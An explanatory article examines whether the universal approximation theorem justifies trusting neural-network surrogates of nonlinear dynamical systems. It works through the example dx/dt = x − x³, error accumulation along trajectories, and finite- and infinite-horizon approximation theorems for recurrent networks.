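# Does the universal approximation theorem justify trusting a neural network model of a nonlinear system?

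## What is a learned model of a nonlinear system, and what would it mean to trust it?

A learned model of a dynamical system is a function, now usually a neural network, fitted to the system's recorded behaviour so that people can use it in place of the system's equations. Engineers build such models, also called surrogates, of vehicles, engines, chemical plants and the atmosphere, either because nobody has written down the true equations or because solving them takes too long. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) survey the practice in *Control-Oriented System Identification* and trace the use of neural networks for it back to the 1990s. A controller may use the model to plan its next moves, and a safety engineer may use it to simulate faults that would be too dangerous to try on the real machine.

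People usually expect a neural network to be able to model a nonlinear system because of the universal approximation theorem, a family of results that mathematicians began to prove in the late 1980s. Roughly, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some neural network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region. This is a strong result about networks in general, but whether it gives a reason to trust a particular network trained on a particular dataset is harder to settle and depends on what "trust" means.

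### States, rules and trajectories

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it will do next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and its speed. A dynamical system is a rule for how the state changes. In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state and the function f, called the vector field, gives the rate of change at every state. In discrete time, the rule gives the next state from the current one, x(k+1) = f(x(k)). A trajectory is the curve or sequence of states that the rule produces from a given starting state.

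Machines also have inputs, such as a steering angle or a fuel valve, so control engineers usually write f(x, u), where u is the input. When a control law sets u from the current state x, the system again has the form dx/dt = f(x), so little is lost by using the simpler notation.

The system dx/dt = x − x³, with x between −2 and 2, is a small nonlinear example that shows most of what matters. The rate of change is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a trajectory that starts at one of these states stays there. Between 0 and 1 the rate is positive and x rises, and above 1 it is negative and x falls. Trajectories on both sides therefore approach 1, which makes it a stable state. By symmetry, −1 is also stable. The flow points away from 0 on both sides, so the slightest nudge from 0 sends the system towards −1 or 1. The rate is 6 at x = −2 and −6 at x = 2, so the flow points inwards at both ends and no trajectory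 leaves the interval.

We can also picture this system as a landscape where the state always slides downhill. A script from FOSSEE, an Indian project for open-source software in teaching, plots the landscape for the same system, using an example from Steven Strogatz's textbook *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos*. The curve is −x²/2 + x⁴/4, plotted from −2 to 2, and it has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hilltop at 0.

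Unusually for a nonlinear system, the equation also has an exact solution. Lecture notes from the University of Michigan derive it for the general form dx/dt = ax − bx³. With a = b = 1 and a starting state x₀ other than 0, it becomes

x(t) = x₀ / √( x₀² + (1 − x₀²) e^(−2t) ).

As t grows, the exponential term decays to zero, and x(t) tends to 1 from every positive start and to −1 from every negative one. The trajectory from 0.01 reaches only about 0.2 after 3 units of time, but is within a thousandth of 1 after 8. The trajectory from −0.01 starts just 0.02 away from it and tends to −1, so their limits are 2 units apart.

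### How a network comes to stand in for the system

Suppose nobody knows the formula x − x³ and only measurements are available. A discrete-time model is trained on pairs of a state and the next state. With a reading every 0.1 units of time, the state 0.5 is paired with 0.538. A continuous-time model is trained on pairs of a state and its rate of change, which at 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

Rates of change are often hard to measure. A neural ODE, a differential equation whose vector field is a neural network, can be trained without measuring them. A numerical solver integrates the network from one recorded time to the next, and training compares the result with the system's recorded state. Sivaranjani and colleagues note that this integration can require a lot of computation. They also note that the plain method of fitting a model to predict each state from the previous one needs measurements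 of the full state, which many real systems do not provide.

The network itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. For a single state variable and one hidden layer it has the form

N(x) = c₁σ(a₁x + b₁) + … + cₘσ(aₘx + bₘ) + d,

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. Training adjusts the a's, b's, c's and d, usually by many small steps in whichever direction lowers the error on the data. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the common choice of error, the mean squared error:

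(1/M) × the sum over all M pairs of ‖yⱼ − N(xⱼ)‖²,

where yⱼ is the recorded successor (or rate) that belongs to the state xⱼ. In their version the network may also supply just a correction to a physical model that the engineer already has.

Mean squared error is an average over sampled states, while uniform error is the largest gap between N(x) and f(x) over every state in the region, sampled or not. A model can have a small mean squared error and a large uniform error. For example, a model might match x − x³ exactly except for one triangular spike of error, 1 unit high and 0.012 units wide at its base. Its mean squared error, averaged evenly over the interval from −2 to 2, is 0.001, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.03, but its uniform error is 1. If the spike sits at 0.5 and points downwards, it reverses the flow there, and every trajectory of the model that starts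 between 0 and the spike stops at the spike instead of reaching 1.

### Four things that "trust" can mean

The least demanding kind of trust is expecting the model's error to be small on new data from the same source as the training data. An ordinary held-out test measures that error, and this kind of trust is enough for many purposes. But the test barely covers states that are rare in that source. A trajectory of the example system that starts at 0.5 passes 0.95 after about 1.7 units of time, so in a recording 10 units long, more than four-fifths of the readings lie within 0.05 of the stable state at 1. A test set made from such recordings would contain almost no readings near 0, where small differences in the state matter most to where the system ends up.

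Somebody might instead want the uniform error to be small, meaning that the error is small at every state in the region. This is a much stronger requirement. If the uniform error is at most ε, then the mean squared error on noise-free data from the region is at most ε², whatever the source of the data. The spike shows that a small mean squared error does not guarantee a small uniform error.

Other users want the model's long-run behaviour to be right, and errors at single states don't matter to them. In the example, the model should have stable states near −1 and 1, an unstable one near 0, and no others, and it should send each starting state to the correct side. A model of an oscillating system would need a cycle of the right size and period. A model of the atmosphere might need to get the climate right long after its forecasts for particular days have stopped being useful. Anyone making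 such a claim has to specify its horizon, the length of time over which it is meant to hold.

The most demanding kind is a proof. A specification states precisely what a system must do or avoid, and formal verification rigorously establishes whether the system satisfies it. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give the example of a vehicle that has to reach a target region while avoiding obstacles. A specification for the small system might be that no trajectory starting between 0.5 and 2 ever falls below 0.4. For a learned model N of that system, it is enough to check that N(0.4) is positive, because the flow at 0.4 then points upwards and no trajectory of the model can cross that state on the way down. This proves that the model satisfies the specification, but not that the system does, since nobody has yet shown that f(0.4)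 is positive too.

These meanings are easy to confuse. An engineer who needs to predict the next half-second of a car's motion can accept the least demanding one, but an engineer who has to certify that the car will never leave its lane needs a more demanding one, however good the test results look.

### From the theorem to trust, link by link

Spelled out in full, the argument from the theorem to a trustworthy model goes like this:

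1. A good network exists.
2. Training finds it.
3. Tests confirm that training has found it.
4. The network's trajectories follow the system's.
5. So conclusions drawn from the model hold for the system.

The universal approximation theorem shows only that a good network exists, not that training will find it. Tests check the trained network at finitely many states, whereas the theorem concerns all of them. Even if the network's error is small at every state, the network is only close to f in the rates of change or single steps it predicts, and these small errors accumulate along a trajectory over the whole prediction horizon.

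The conclusion needs something more again, namely a figure for the gap between the model and the real system. Samari and colleagues call it the indirect approach to fit a model first and analyse it afterwards, and they judge that the mismatch between such a model and the true dynamics is still hard to quantify. In their view this confines the approach mainly to linear systems and to particular classes of nonlinear ones. (The work they cite for the limits of nonlinear identification dates from 2006, so that part of the verdict may be too gloomy.)

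Each link therefore needs its own argument. The theorem and a small test error don't make a complete case together, because the theorem bounds the uniform error of a network that nobody has, while the test estimates the average error of the network that training produced.

### Where the inference appears

Few researchers would endorse all five lines as written, but the first and last do appear close together in the literature, sometimes in one sentence. Sivaranjani and colleagues write that a feedforward network is a universal approximator and "thus is able to model almost all systems" whose functions are continuous, over a compact set (a closed and bounded one). They state the theorem's conditions correctly, but their conclusion does not follow from the theorem alone. The theorem concerns the approximation of a function, and a usable model of a system also requires everything between the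 first line and the last.

*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) makes a bolder version of the argument, that the flexibility of networks "means that one can easily use the neural network architecture" to train evolution operators, the maps that carry a state forward in time, for prediction. The theorem does not establish whether training is easy. Schoellig and colleagues write that when engineers know little about a system, neural networks are "often adopted because of their universal approximation capabilities". Their tutorial reviews ten years of work in the field, so this is decent evidence that the practice is widespread.

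The same reasoning appears in work on controllers. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) trains a network to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over predicted future states. The paper attributes the network's ability to learn the controller's input-output mapping to the theorem.

Most of these authors go further. Schoellig and colleagues warn that guarantees for the controlled system are harder to obtain because networks are black boxes. Sivaranjani and colleagues base their survey on the premise that plain machine learning is not enough for control, and that properties such as energy conservation should be imposed on models during fitting or by design. The work on imitating model predictive control derives a worst-case error bound from the density of the training data and from Lipschitz constants, which limit how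 fast a function can change between states.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) provide perhaps the most instructive case in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*. They cite the theorem to justify learning unknown dynamics with a mean squared loss, which is the usual inference. They then use an automated solver to check stability, taking into account a bound on the model's error at states they never sampled. The theorem implies that a suitable network exists, but they derive the error bound for the network they trained from Lipschitz constants, the spacing of the samples and the largest error measured at them. This requires a Lipschitz constant for the true system, which they assume they know.

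## What does the universal approximation theorem prove?

The modern form of the theorem, as Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020), in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*, give it in their survey of the field, concerns networks with a single hidden layer. Take any continuous activation function σ that is not a polynomial, such as tanh. Then:

For every continuous function f, every compact (closed and bounded) region K and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network N such that |N(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K.

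The network comes last in that sentence, so it may depend on everything before it. A different f needs a different network, and a smaller ε usually needs a larger one. Gühring and colleagues add that, for the usual activation functions, no fixed number of hidden units is enough for every f and every ε.

In the worked example, f(x) is x − x³ and K is the interval from −2 to 2. If ε is 0.01, the theorem guarantees that some network has a uniform error of at most 0.01, meaning that its output is within 0.01 of the true rate of change at every state in the interval. When the state has several components, the same guarantee applies to each component of f separately.

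### From sigmoids to almost any activation

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem on the unit cube for continuous sigmoidal activations, which approach 0 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive inputs. Suppose networks could not get arbitrarily close to some continuous function. Two standard theorems (Hahn–Banach and Riesz) then imply that some nonzero combination of positive and negative weight could be spread over the cube so that every possible hidden unit averages to zero. But a sigmoidal unit with very large input weights is almost a step, 0 on one side of a plane and 1 on the other. The total weight on each side of every plane would therefore also have to be zero, and Cybenko showed that this leaves no weight anywhere, which is a contradiction. The proof establishes that an approximating network exists without constructing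 one.

In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for any "squashing" activation, meaning a sigmoidal one that never decreases. They also extended it to Borel measurable functions, a very broad class that includes functions with jumps, which requires a weaker definition of closeness. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, gives the example of a function that is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Every continuous function differs from it by at least 1/2 somewhere. Cybenko shows that a network can approximate such a function accurately outside a set of arbitrarily small volume, but the result does not guarantee where that set lies. So the uniform version does not cover a bouncing ball, whose velocity flips on impact, or a heater that a thermostat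 switches on and off.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that the universal approximation theorem holds for every continuous activation function except polynomials. If the activation function σ is a polynomial of degree k, every sum of hidden units is also a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units there are.

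The constants inside the units also matter. A tanh network with no added constants always gives 0 at x = 0, where x − x³ + 0.1 equals 0.1, so its error there is always 0.1.

### A proof by way of polynomials

The proof by Leshno and colleagues is easiest to follow for one variable and a smooth σ. Take two hidden units whose input weights differ by a small amount h, and form

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h.

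The difference quotient [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h is a network. As h shrinks, it approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + b). Setting w = 0 leaves x times the constant σ′(b), so networks can approximate the function x as closely as we like. Differentiating k times in the same way gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at b. Since σ is not a polynomial, for each k there is some b where that derivative isn't zero. So networks can approximate every power of x, and therefore every polynomial. Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, so networks can too.

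Leshno and colleagues extend the result from one variable to many by using the fact that sums of functions, each depending on a single weighted combination of the variables, can approximate any continuous function. If the activation function has corners or jumps, they first smooth it by averaging.

For x − x³ the recipe doesn't even need Weierstrass, because the target is already a polynomial. With tanh and h = 0.0125 it gives

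N(x) = 256,000 tanh(0.025x) − 511,920 tanh(0.0125x).

This network has two hidden units and stays within 0.01 of x − x³ everywhere from −2 to 2, but it would be a very poor choice in practice because a tiny error in its weights can cause a large error in its output. At x = 2, it computes −6 as the difference between two numbers near 12,800, so if the first output weight were 0.01% too large, the error there would be about 1.3. The theorem allows such a network because, as Cybenko points out, it doesn't limit the number of units or the size of the weights.

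### Building a better network for x − x³

A more practical network comes from joining dots. Divide the interval into equal pieces of width h, mark the value of x − x³ at each division point, and connect the marks with straight lines. On a piece that runs from a to a + h, the gap between the function and the line is

½ × |f″(ξ)| × (x − a)(a + h − x)

for some ξ in the piece. The product of the two brackets is at most h²/4. The second derivative is −6x, which is at most 12 in size, so the gap is at most ½ × 12 × h²/4 = 1.5h². With 49 pieces, h is 4/49 and the bound is 0.009996, just under 0.01. With 48 pieces it would be 0.0104.

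A network can reproduce this broken line exactly if its activation is ReLU, the function max(0, x). With rounded coefficients, the network is

N(x) = 6 − 10.52 ReLU(x + 2) − 0.49 [x₁ ReLU(x − x₁) + … + x₄₈ ReLU(x − x₄₈)],

where x₁ to x₄₈ are the division points inside the interval. The line starts at height 6 with slope −10.52, and each further unit switches on at a division point and bends it a little. That makes 49 hidden units, with no weight larger than about 10.5.

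This network's error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 at every state, sampled or not. The guarantee comes from knowing the exact value of f at 50 points and a bound on f″ over the whole interval, not from the theorem.

An engineer who knows less about f needs more pieces to certify the same tolerance. Suppose the engineer can measure f exactly but knows only that its Lipschitz constant is 11, the steepest slope that x − x³ reaches on the interval. The gap on a piece could then be as large as 11h/2, so certifying the tolerance takes 2,200 pieces. If the engineer knows no bound on the steepness, no number of exact measurements is enough, because f could have a narrow spike between any two of them.

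### How the size grows

The two counts, 49 and 2,200, follow a general pattern. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the number of pieces grows like 1/√ε if the function has two bounded derivatives and like 1/ε if it has only one. For a function of n variables with s bounded derivatives, Gühring and colleagues report that on the order of ε^(−n/s) hidden units are enough when the activation is suitably smooth.

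With ε = 0.01 and s = 2, and ignoring constants, that is 10 units for one variable, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Even a single rigid body moving freely in space has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. If the function is smoother, with s = 4, the trillion drops to a million.

The survey also collects lower bounds, which show that cleverer constructions can't remove this growth in general. To reach even an average error of ε for every function in the class, a network with one hidden layer needs at least on the order of ε^(−(n−1)/s) units. Deep ReLU networks can do somewhat better, but for uniform error their number of weights must still grow at least like ε^(−n/2s). These bounds describe the hardest functions in the class, and a particular function may be far easier to approximate, as the two-unit network for x − x³ shows.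 Cybenko suspected in 1989 that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of functions for which the outlook is better. Write f as a sum of waves, and let C be the total of their amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency:

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

C is large when f oscillates a lot. Barron proved that on a ball of radius r, some sigmoidal network with m hidden units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/m. The exponent of m does not depend on the number of variables, n. Methods that combine m functions fixed in advance, such as polynomial and Fourier expansions, can't beat the order of m^(−2/n) across the same class. They need about 2ⁿ times as many terms to halve the root-mean-square error, which is roughly a thousand times as many for ten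 variables. For a network, four times as many units halve Barron's bound on that error in any dimension. Networks have this advantage because the weights inside their units can adapt to f.

Barron's bound is on the average error, not the uniform error, though he mentions later work that extends it. C can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, although Barron lists many functions for which it grows only like n or √n. His result shows that a network of reasonable size can suffice even with many variables if C is modest, but relying on this requires knowing that C is modest.

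### What the statement leaves out

The theorem therefore gives no usable network size for an unknown f. Estimating the size requires a bound on the derivatives of f, on C, or on a similar quantity, and that bound has to come from other information about the system.

The theorem also gives no way to find the weights. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning. Barron did show, using a lemma by Lee Jones, that one can choose the units one at a time and keep the same error bound, but he knew of no algorithm that provably produces accurate estimates in time polynomial in the number of variables. The amount of data that any method needs is a separate problem.

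The guarantee also applies only on K. Beyond x = 2 the 49-unit network is linear, so at x = 3 it gives −16.5 when the true rate is −24, and at x = 10 it gives −90 instead of −990. These errors don't matter in the example because no trajectory leaves the interval. For a real machine, somebody has to establish a region that its trajectories stay in, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network's slopes are close to those of f, and slopes help determine whether a state is stable. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to f changes its values by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1990), in *Universal approximation of an unknown mapping and its derivatives using multilayer feedforward networks*, proved that networks can approximate a function and its derivatives at the same time, under certain conditions on the activation. Hornik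 relaxed these conditions a year later, showing that it is enough for σ to be bounded and nonconstant and to have as many continuous derivatives as one wants to match. The slope of the two-unit tanh network, for example, stays within 0.025 of the true slope across the interval.

ReLU has a corner and is unbounded, so Hornik's theorem does not apply to it. According to Gühring and colleagues, deep ReLU networks can match first derivatives too, but the size now grows roughly like ε^(−n/(s−1)). For example, the slope of the broken line with 49 pieces is wrong by almost 0.5 near the ends of the interval, and guaranteeing a slope error of at most 0.01 takes 2,400 pieces. These are still existence theorems, so they show that some network gets the slopes right, but not that every network with accurate values does.

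The theorem also doesn't provide a test of whether a given network is a good approximation, and a finite set of readings can't provide one on its own. Gühring and colleagues cite a result that, for a suitable sigmoidal activation, some network with 50 hidden units fits any 99 pairs of inputs and outputs as closely as we like. Some network can therefore fit 98 correct readings of x − x³ along with one absurd value at a state between them. Checking that network against only the 98 correct readings would not reveal the error.

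### Polynomials have the same property

Weierstrass's theorem is the same kind of existence result, for polynomials instead of networks. For every continuous function f on a closed interval and every ε > 0, there is a polynomial within ε of f throughout the interval. Yet nobody would trust a particular polynomial fitted to data because of this theorem.

For example, the polynomial −x⁵ + 4x³ − 3x equals x − x³ at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so perfect readings at those five states would fit both equally well. The polynomial factors as −x(x² − 1)(x² − 3). In its flow, 0 is stable and −1 and 1 are unstable, the reverse of the real system, and two new stable states appear near −1.73 and 1.73. The uniform error is about 3.6.

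Five readings are too few for a polynomial of degree five, but Weierstrass's theorem doesn't cover data or fitting, and neither does the universal approximation theorem for networks. Universality is also no reason to prefer networks to polynomials, since polynomials have it too, and Leshno and colleagues derive the result for networks from Weierstrass's theorem. The case for networks has to rest on other things, such as Barron's approximation rates and how well networks have worked in practice.

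### Does it follow that complex systems can't be learned?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith draw a much larger conclusion from the gap between the existence of a suitable network and the ability to learn it. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human beings and their environment are complex systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Some opponents reply with the universal approximation theorem, arguing that if intelligent behaviour is a function, a large enough network can represent it.

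Landgrebe and Smith accept that representational capacity is "not the bottleneck", but they deny that this shows anyone can learn, or even specify, the right function for a complex system. They point out that the theorem does not show that training will find the function. They add that it covers only a fixed function on a compact region, while complex systems have open and shifting domains, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate.

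This reading of the theorem is correct. But the theorem leaves open whether training succeeds, so it can't show that training must fail, and the impossibility claim needs other support. Landgrebe and Smith argue for it from non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long trajectory equals the average over all possible trajectories. When a process isn't ergodic, they argue, the data a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data, and a small training error guarantees nothing about future performance.

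The system dx/dt = x − x³ is non-ergodic by their definition. Trajectories that start positive average 1 in the long run and those that start negative average −1, while the average over starting points spread evenly across the interval is 0. Yet a network with 49 hidden units models the system to within 0.01 at every state in the interval, so the bound holds whatever distribution the states come from. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a system impossible to model.

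It does make the data harder to get. Someone who records only trajectories that start above 0 never sees the stable state at −1. Recording some trajectories that start below 0 fixes this here, but nobody can restart an economy from a different state.

Landgrebe and Smith would probably dismiss this as a toy example. They discuss a simple non-ergodic gamble themselves, and warn that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That's fair, but it means their argument has to rest on other properties of those systems, such as the lack of a stable phase space (the set of possible states). They would need to show that these properties rule out every useful approximation, which they assert more than they demonstrate.

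There are also positive results about learning, under assumptions that the universal approximation theorem doesn't make. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that with M samples and a well-chosen number of units, the mean squared error of a fitted network is at most on the order of C√((n/M) log M), which shrinks to zero as the data grow. This result requires a fixed function with a finite C and data from a fixed source, which is much like the stability that Landgrebe and Smith say complex systems lack. Whether that stability holds depends on the system, and for many machines it may well hold. Even for complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith allow models that are partial, approximate and good for limited purposes, which is often all an engineer wants from a surrogate.

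## Do the versions of the theorem for dynamical systems promise more?

The classical theorem concerns a single evaluation of f. Users of a learned model usually want trajectories, and computing one means applying the model repeatedly, with each step starting where the last one ended. Bishop (2022), in *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, calls these two tasks map approximation and trajectory approximation. Map approximation is essentially what the classical theorem covers. In trajectory approximation, every step adds a new error and carries forward the earlier ones.

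Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem for whole trajectories. These guarantee more than the original theorem, but for most systems only up to a time horizon fixed in advance.

### How errors grow along a trajectory

Let x follow the system, dx/dt = f(x), and let y follow the network, dy/dt = N(y), from the same starting state. Suppose the uniform error of N is at most ε. The difference between the two rates of change splits into two parts:

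f(x) − N(y) = [f(x) − f(y)] + [f(y) − N(y)].

The first part arises because the trajectories are in different places. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, this part is at most L times the gap between x and y. The second part is the network's own error at y, which is at most ε. So a gap of size g grows at a rate of at most Lg + ε. A gap that starts at zero and always grows at exactly this rate reaches

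(ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

at time T, and the real gap can't be larger. This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. For a model that works in steps, the same argument limits the gap after k steps to ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

A network can approximate x − x³ to within ε = 0.02 on the interval from −2 to 2 using a broken line with 35 pieces. The Lipschitz constant is 11, so the bound on the trajectory error at T = 1 is about 109. This bound is useless because the interval is only 4 units wide.

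The trouble is that the steepest slope, −11, occurs at the ends of the interval, where neighbouring trajectories rush towards each other. The Lipschitz constant ignores the sign of the slope and treats this as if they were rushing apart. The one-sided constant μ keeps the sign. It is the smallest number for which

(x − y)(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ μ(x − y)²

for every pair of states, and it can replace L in the bound. For x − x³ the largest signed slope is 1, at x = 0, so μ = 1. The bound is then 0.034 at T = 1, which is useful, but it passes 2, the distance between the two stable states, at about T = 4.6.

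The error can grow about as much as this second bound allows. The model N(x) = x − x³ + 0.02 has a uniform error of exactly 0.02. If both start at 0, the true system stays there, while the model drifts to 0.034 in one unit of time, which matches the bound. If both start at −0.01, the system tends to −1 and the model to about 1.01.

A longer horizon therefore requires a much more accurate network. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at T = 10, ε must be below 0.0000046, and a broken line that is certain to achieve this has 2,300 pieces. At T = 20, it has about 341,000. With the Lipschitz constant of 11 instead of the one-sided constant, the same method would need more than 10²⁴ pieces for T = 10. The theorem is true for any finite T because these networks all exist, but the network given by its proof may be too large for anyone to build.

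### Theorems for a finite horizon

Most of the trajectory theorems concern recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back in as input and so have an internal state that changes over time. Funahashi and Nakamura proved the best-known one in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems* (1992), and the result appeared in a journal the following year. They assume that f is continuously differentiable, that the horizon T is finite, and that every trajectory from the chosen starting states stays in a compact region until T. Then for any tolerance there is a continuous-time recurrent network whose output units stay within that tolerance of the trajectory until T, provided its hidden units also start in a suitable state.

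The proof starts from the bound just derived, which Funahashi and Nakamura take from a textbook by Hirsch and Smale. They choose an ordinary network close enough to f that the bound at time T is below the tolerance, and then turn this network into a recurrent one. *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015) builds a training method on this reduction. The method simulates the system by approximating its vector field "sufficiently closely", and how close the approximation must be depends exponentially on the horizon T.

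Funahashi and Nakamura also show that for any continuous curve over a finite time, some recurrent network can reproduce it, whether or not a dynamical system produced the curve. A network that reproduces one recorded trajectory perfectly may therefore have learned nothing about how the system behaves from other starting states.

Later results cover systems with inputs, such as machines. Eduardo Sontag surveyed early ones in *Neural Nets as Systems Models and Controllers* (1992). In *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023), Jiang, Li and colleagues place the work he covered among the results for bounded time, and note that results for unbounded time generally require stricter conditions.

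Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, treat discrete-time systems with inputs and a hidden state observed only through an output. Their proof requires a finite number of time steps and a compact set that contains all the states and inputs. They state the theorem for any measurable rule, but part of the proof assumes a small uniform error, which is impossible for a rule that jumps, such as Hornik's step function. The result is safe for continuous rules. They also call their proof "a justification" for using recurrent networks "in many real-world applications", but an existence proof cannot provide that.

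Aguiar, Das and Johansson (2023), in *Universal approximation of flows of control systems by recurrent neural networks*, approximate the flow function instead of f. This is the function that takes a time, a starting state and an input signal and gives the state at that time. They assume:

- a finite horizon and compact sets of starting states and input parameters;
- inputs that a computer could generate, such as a signal that stays constant during each control period;
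- a continuously differentiable f whose trajectories exist for all time.

The last condition excludes systems such as dx/dt = x², where the trajectory from 1 reaches infinity at t = 1.

Learning the flow directly avoids integrating a learned vector field, so errors in the field can't build up during integration. Errors can still accumulate from one control period to the next, because the recurrent network takes one step per period. The proof therefore has to make the one-step error small enough that the total error stays small even after multiplication by a Lipschitz constant at each step.

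Aguiar and colleagues test the idea on the FitzHugh–Nagumo oscillator, a model of a nerve cell whose first equation contains the same x − x³ as the worked example. They trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network on 300 noisy trajectories by minimising mean squared error, and it reproduced the cell's excitable behaviour for an input and starting state outside the training data. This is encouraging, but it is one plotted trajectory. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the LSTM, which has a more elaborate internal structure than the networks in the proof. They leave unbounded time, the size of the network and the amount of data it needs to future work.

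### Systems that jump

The classical uniform theorem leaves out systems such as the bouncing ball. To cover them, Sanfelice (2026), in *HyRNN*, treats the ball as a hybrid system, with one continuous rule for its flight and another for the change at impact, and gives the network a part for each. If both rules are Lipschitz and the sets of states where they apply are compact, some network of this kind stays within any given tolerance of the system over a bounded time and a bounded number of jumps. The paper only sketches the proof. The underlying bound on the gap between network and system grows exponentially during each flight, and each impact multiplies it by a Lipschitz constant and adds a new error.

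A substantial limitation is that the network jumps exactly when the true system does, so it must receive the impact times from outside. A surrogate that runs on its own would have to predict them. A ball dropped from 1 metre lands at 4.4 metres per second and, if it keeps 80% of its speed, bounces up at 3.5. If the model bounces a hundredth of a second late, its velocity is wrong by about 8 metres per second during that time, however good its two rules are. Learning where jumps occur remains future work.

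The limit on the number of jumps also matters, because in this idealised model the ball bounces infinitely often within about 4.1 seconds, so any bounded number of jumps ends before that time.

Sanfelice also trained a network on the ball and writes that the error is small, "as guaranteed by Theorem 2.1". That is the classical universal approximation theorem, which guarantees nothing about a trained network. The evidence that the error is small is the simulation itself, and the training task was made easier because the network only had to learn corrections to a baseline prediction of the flight.

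### What an infinite horizon requires

The Grönwall bound grows without limit because it allows the system to amplify old errors. If the system shrinks them instead, the total can stay small for ever. Suppose that trajectories converge at rate c, meaning that

(x − y)(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ −c(x − y)²

for every pair of states, with c above zero. The derivation runs as before, but now a gap of size g grows at a rate of at most ε − cg. Once the gap reaches ε/c, this rate is zero or negative. A gap that starts at zero therefore never exceeds

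ε/c,

whatever the horizon.

Between 0.9 and 2, the slope of x − x³ is at most −1.43. With ε = 0.02, the flows of both the system and the network point inwards at the ends of this range, so neither can leave it. If the two start at the same point in the range, their trajectories stay within 0.02/1.43, or 0.014, of each other for all time.

No positive c works for the whole interval from −2 to 2, because trajectories from −0.01 and 0.01 end up 2 units apart. But the network can go to the wrong stable state only from starting states within about 0.02 of zero. From any start between 0.03 and 2, the rate of change is too large for an error of 0.02 to reverse it before the state reaches 0.9. The network may lag well behind the system for a few units of time, but both eventually enter the range where the gap between them shrinks, and it falls to about 0.014 or less. The same is true for starts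 between −2 and −0.03.

All the infinite-horizon theorems rely on some version of this argument. Bishop acknowledges that they depend mainly on conditions that make the effect of each error on the system fade quickly enough. He credits Hanson and Raginsky with introducing the continuous-time result in 2020. They showed that recurrent networks can approximate stable differential equations uniformly over all time if the inputs are bounded and the trajectories stay in a compact set. Stability here means roughly that trajectories with the same input converge, even if they start apart.

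Bishop's own result does not require a compact set. It covers discrete-time random systems with unbounded states and inputs, provided that they eventually contract on average. In one of his examples, each step applies one of two maps of the plane, chosen with equal probability. Each map stretches distances by 10/9 in one direction and halves them in the other, so neither brings every pair of points closer together. But a stretch in one step is often followed by a shrink in the next, and over two steps the average distance falls by at least a tenth. The more general result uses a weaker measure of error. The guarantee holds at every time, but only for an average over the random inputs, so the error in a particular run can still be large.

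### Systems that forget their inputs

Many engineers describe a system from the outside, as something that turns a history of inputs into an output. The useful condition for such a system is fading memory, which Boyd and Chua made precise in 1985. A system has fading memory if two input histories that have been close in the recent past give outputs that are close now, however much the histories differed long ago. A heated room has fading memory, since last month's heating settings hardly affect its temperature today.

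Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, prove an infinite-horizon theorem under this condition. An echo state network is a recurrent network in which practitioners usually set the internal weights at random and train only the output weights. For any time-invariant system with fading memory, bounded inputs and no dependence on future inputs, some echo state network gives outputs within ε of the system's at all times. The proof divides the tolerance into three parts:

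1. Because memory fades, some function of a finite number of recent inputs matches the system's output to within ε/3.
2. This function is continuous and its inputs are bounded, so by the classical theorem an ordinary network matches it to within another ε/3.
3. Extra units pass each input along from step to step, so that the network still has it when needed. The small errors they make add up to at most ε/3.

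Fading memory thus reduces the infinite-horizon problem to one with finitely many variables. However, the proof relies on internal weights chosen to suit the system, and most people don't build these networks that way. For random internal weights, Gonon and Ortega point to separate results about mean-square error.

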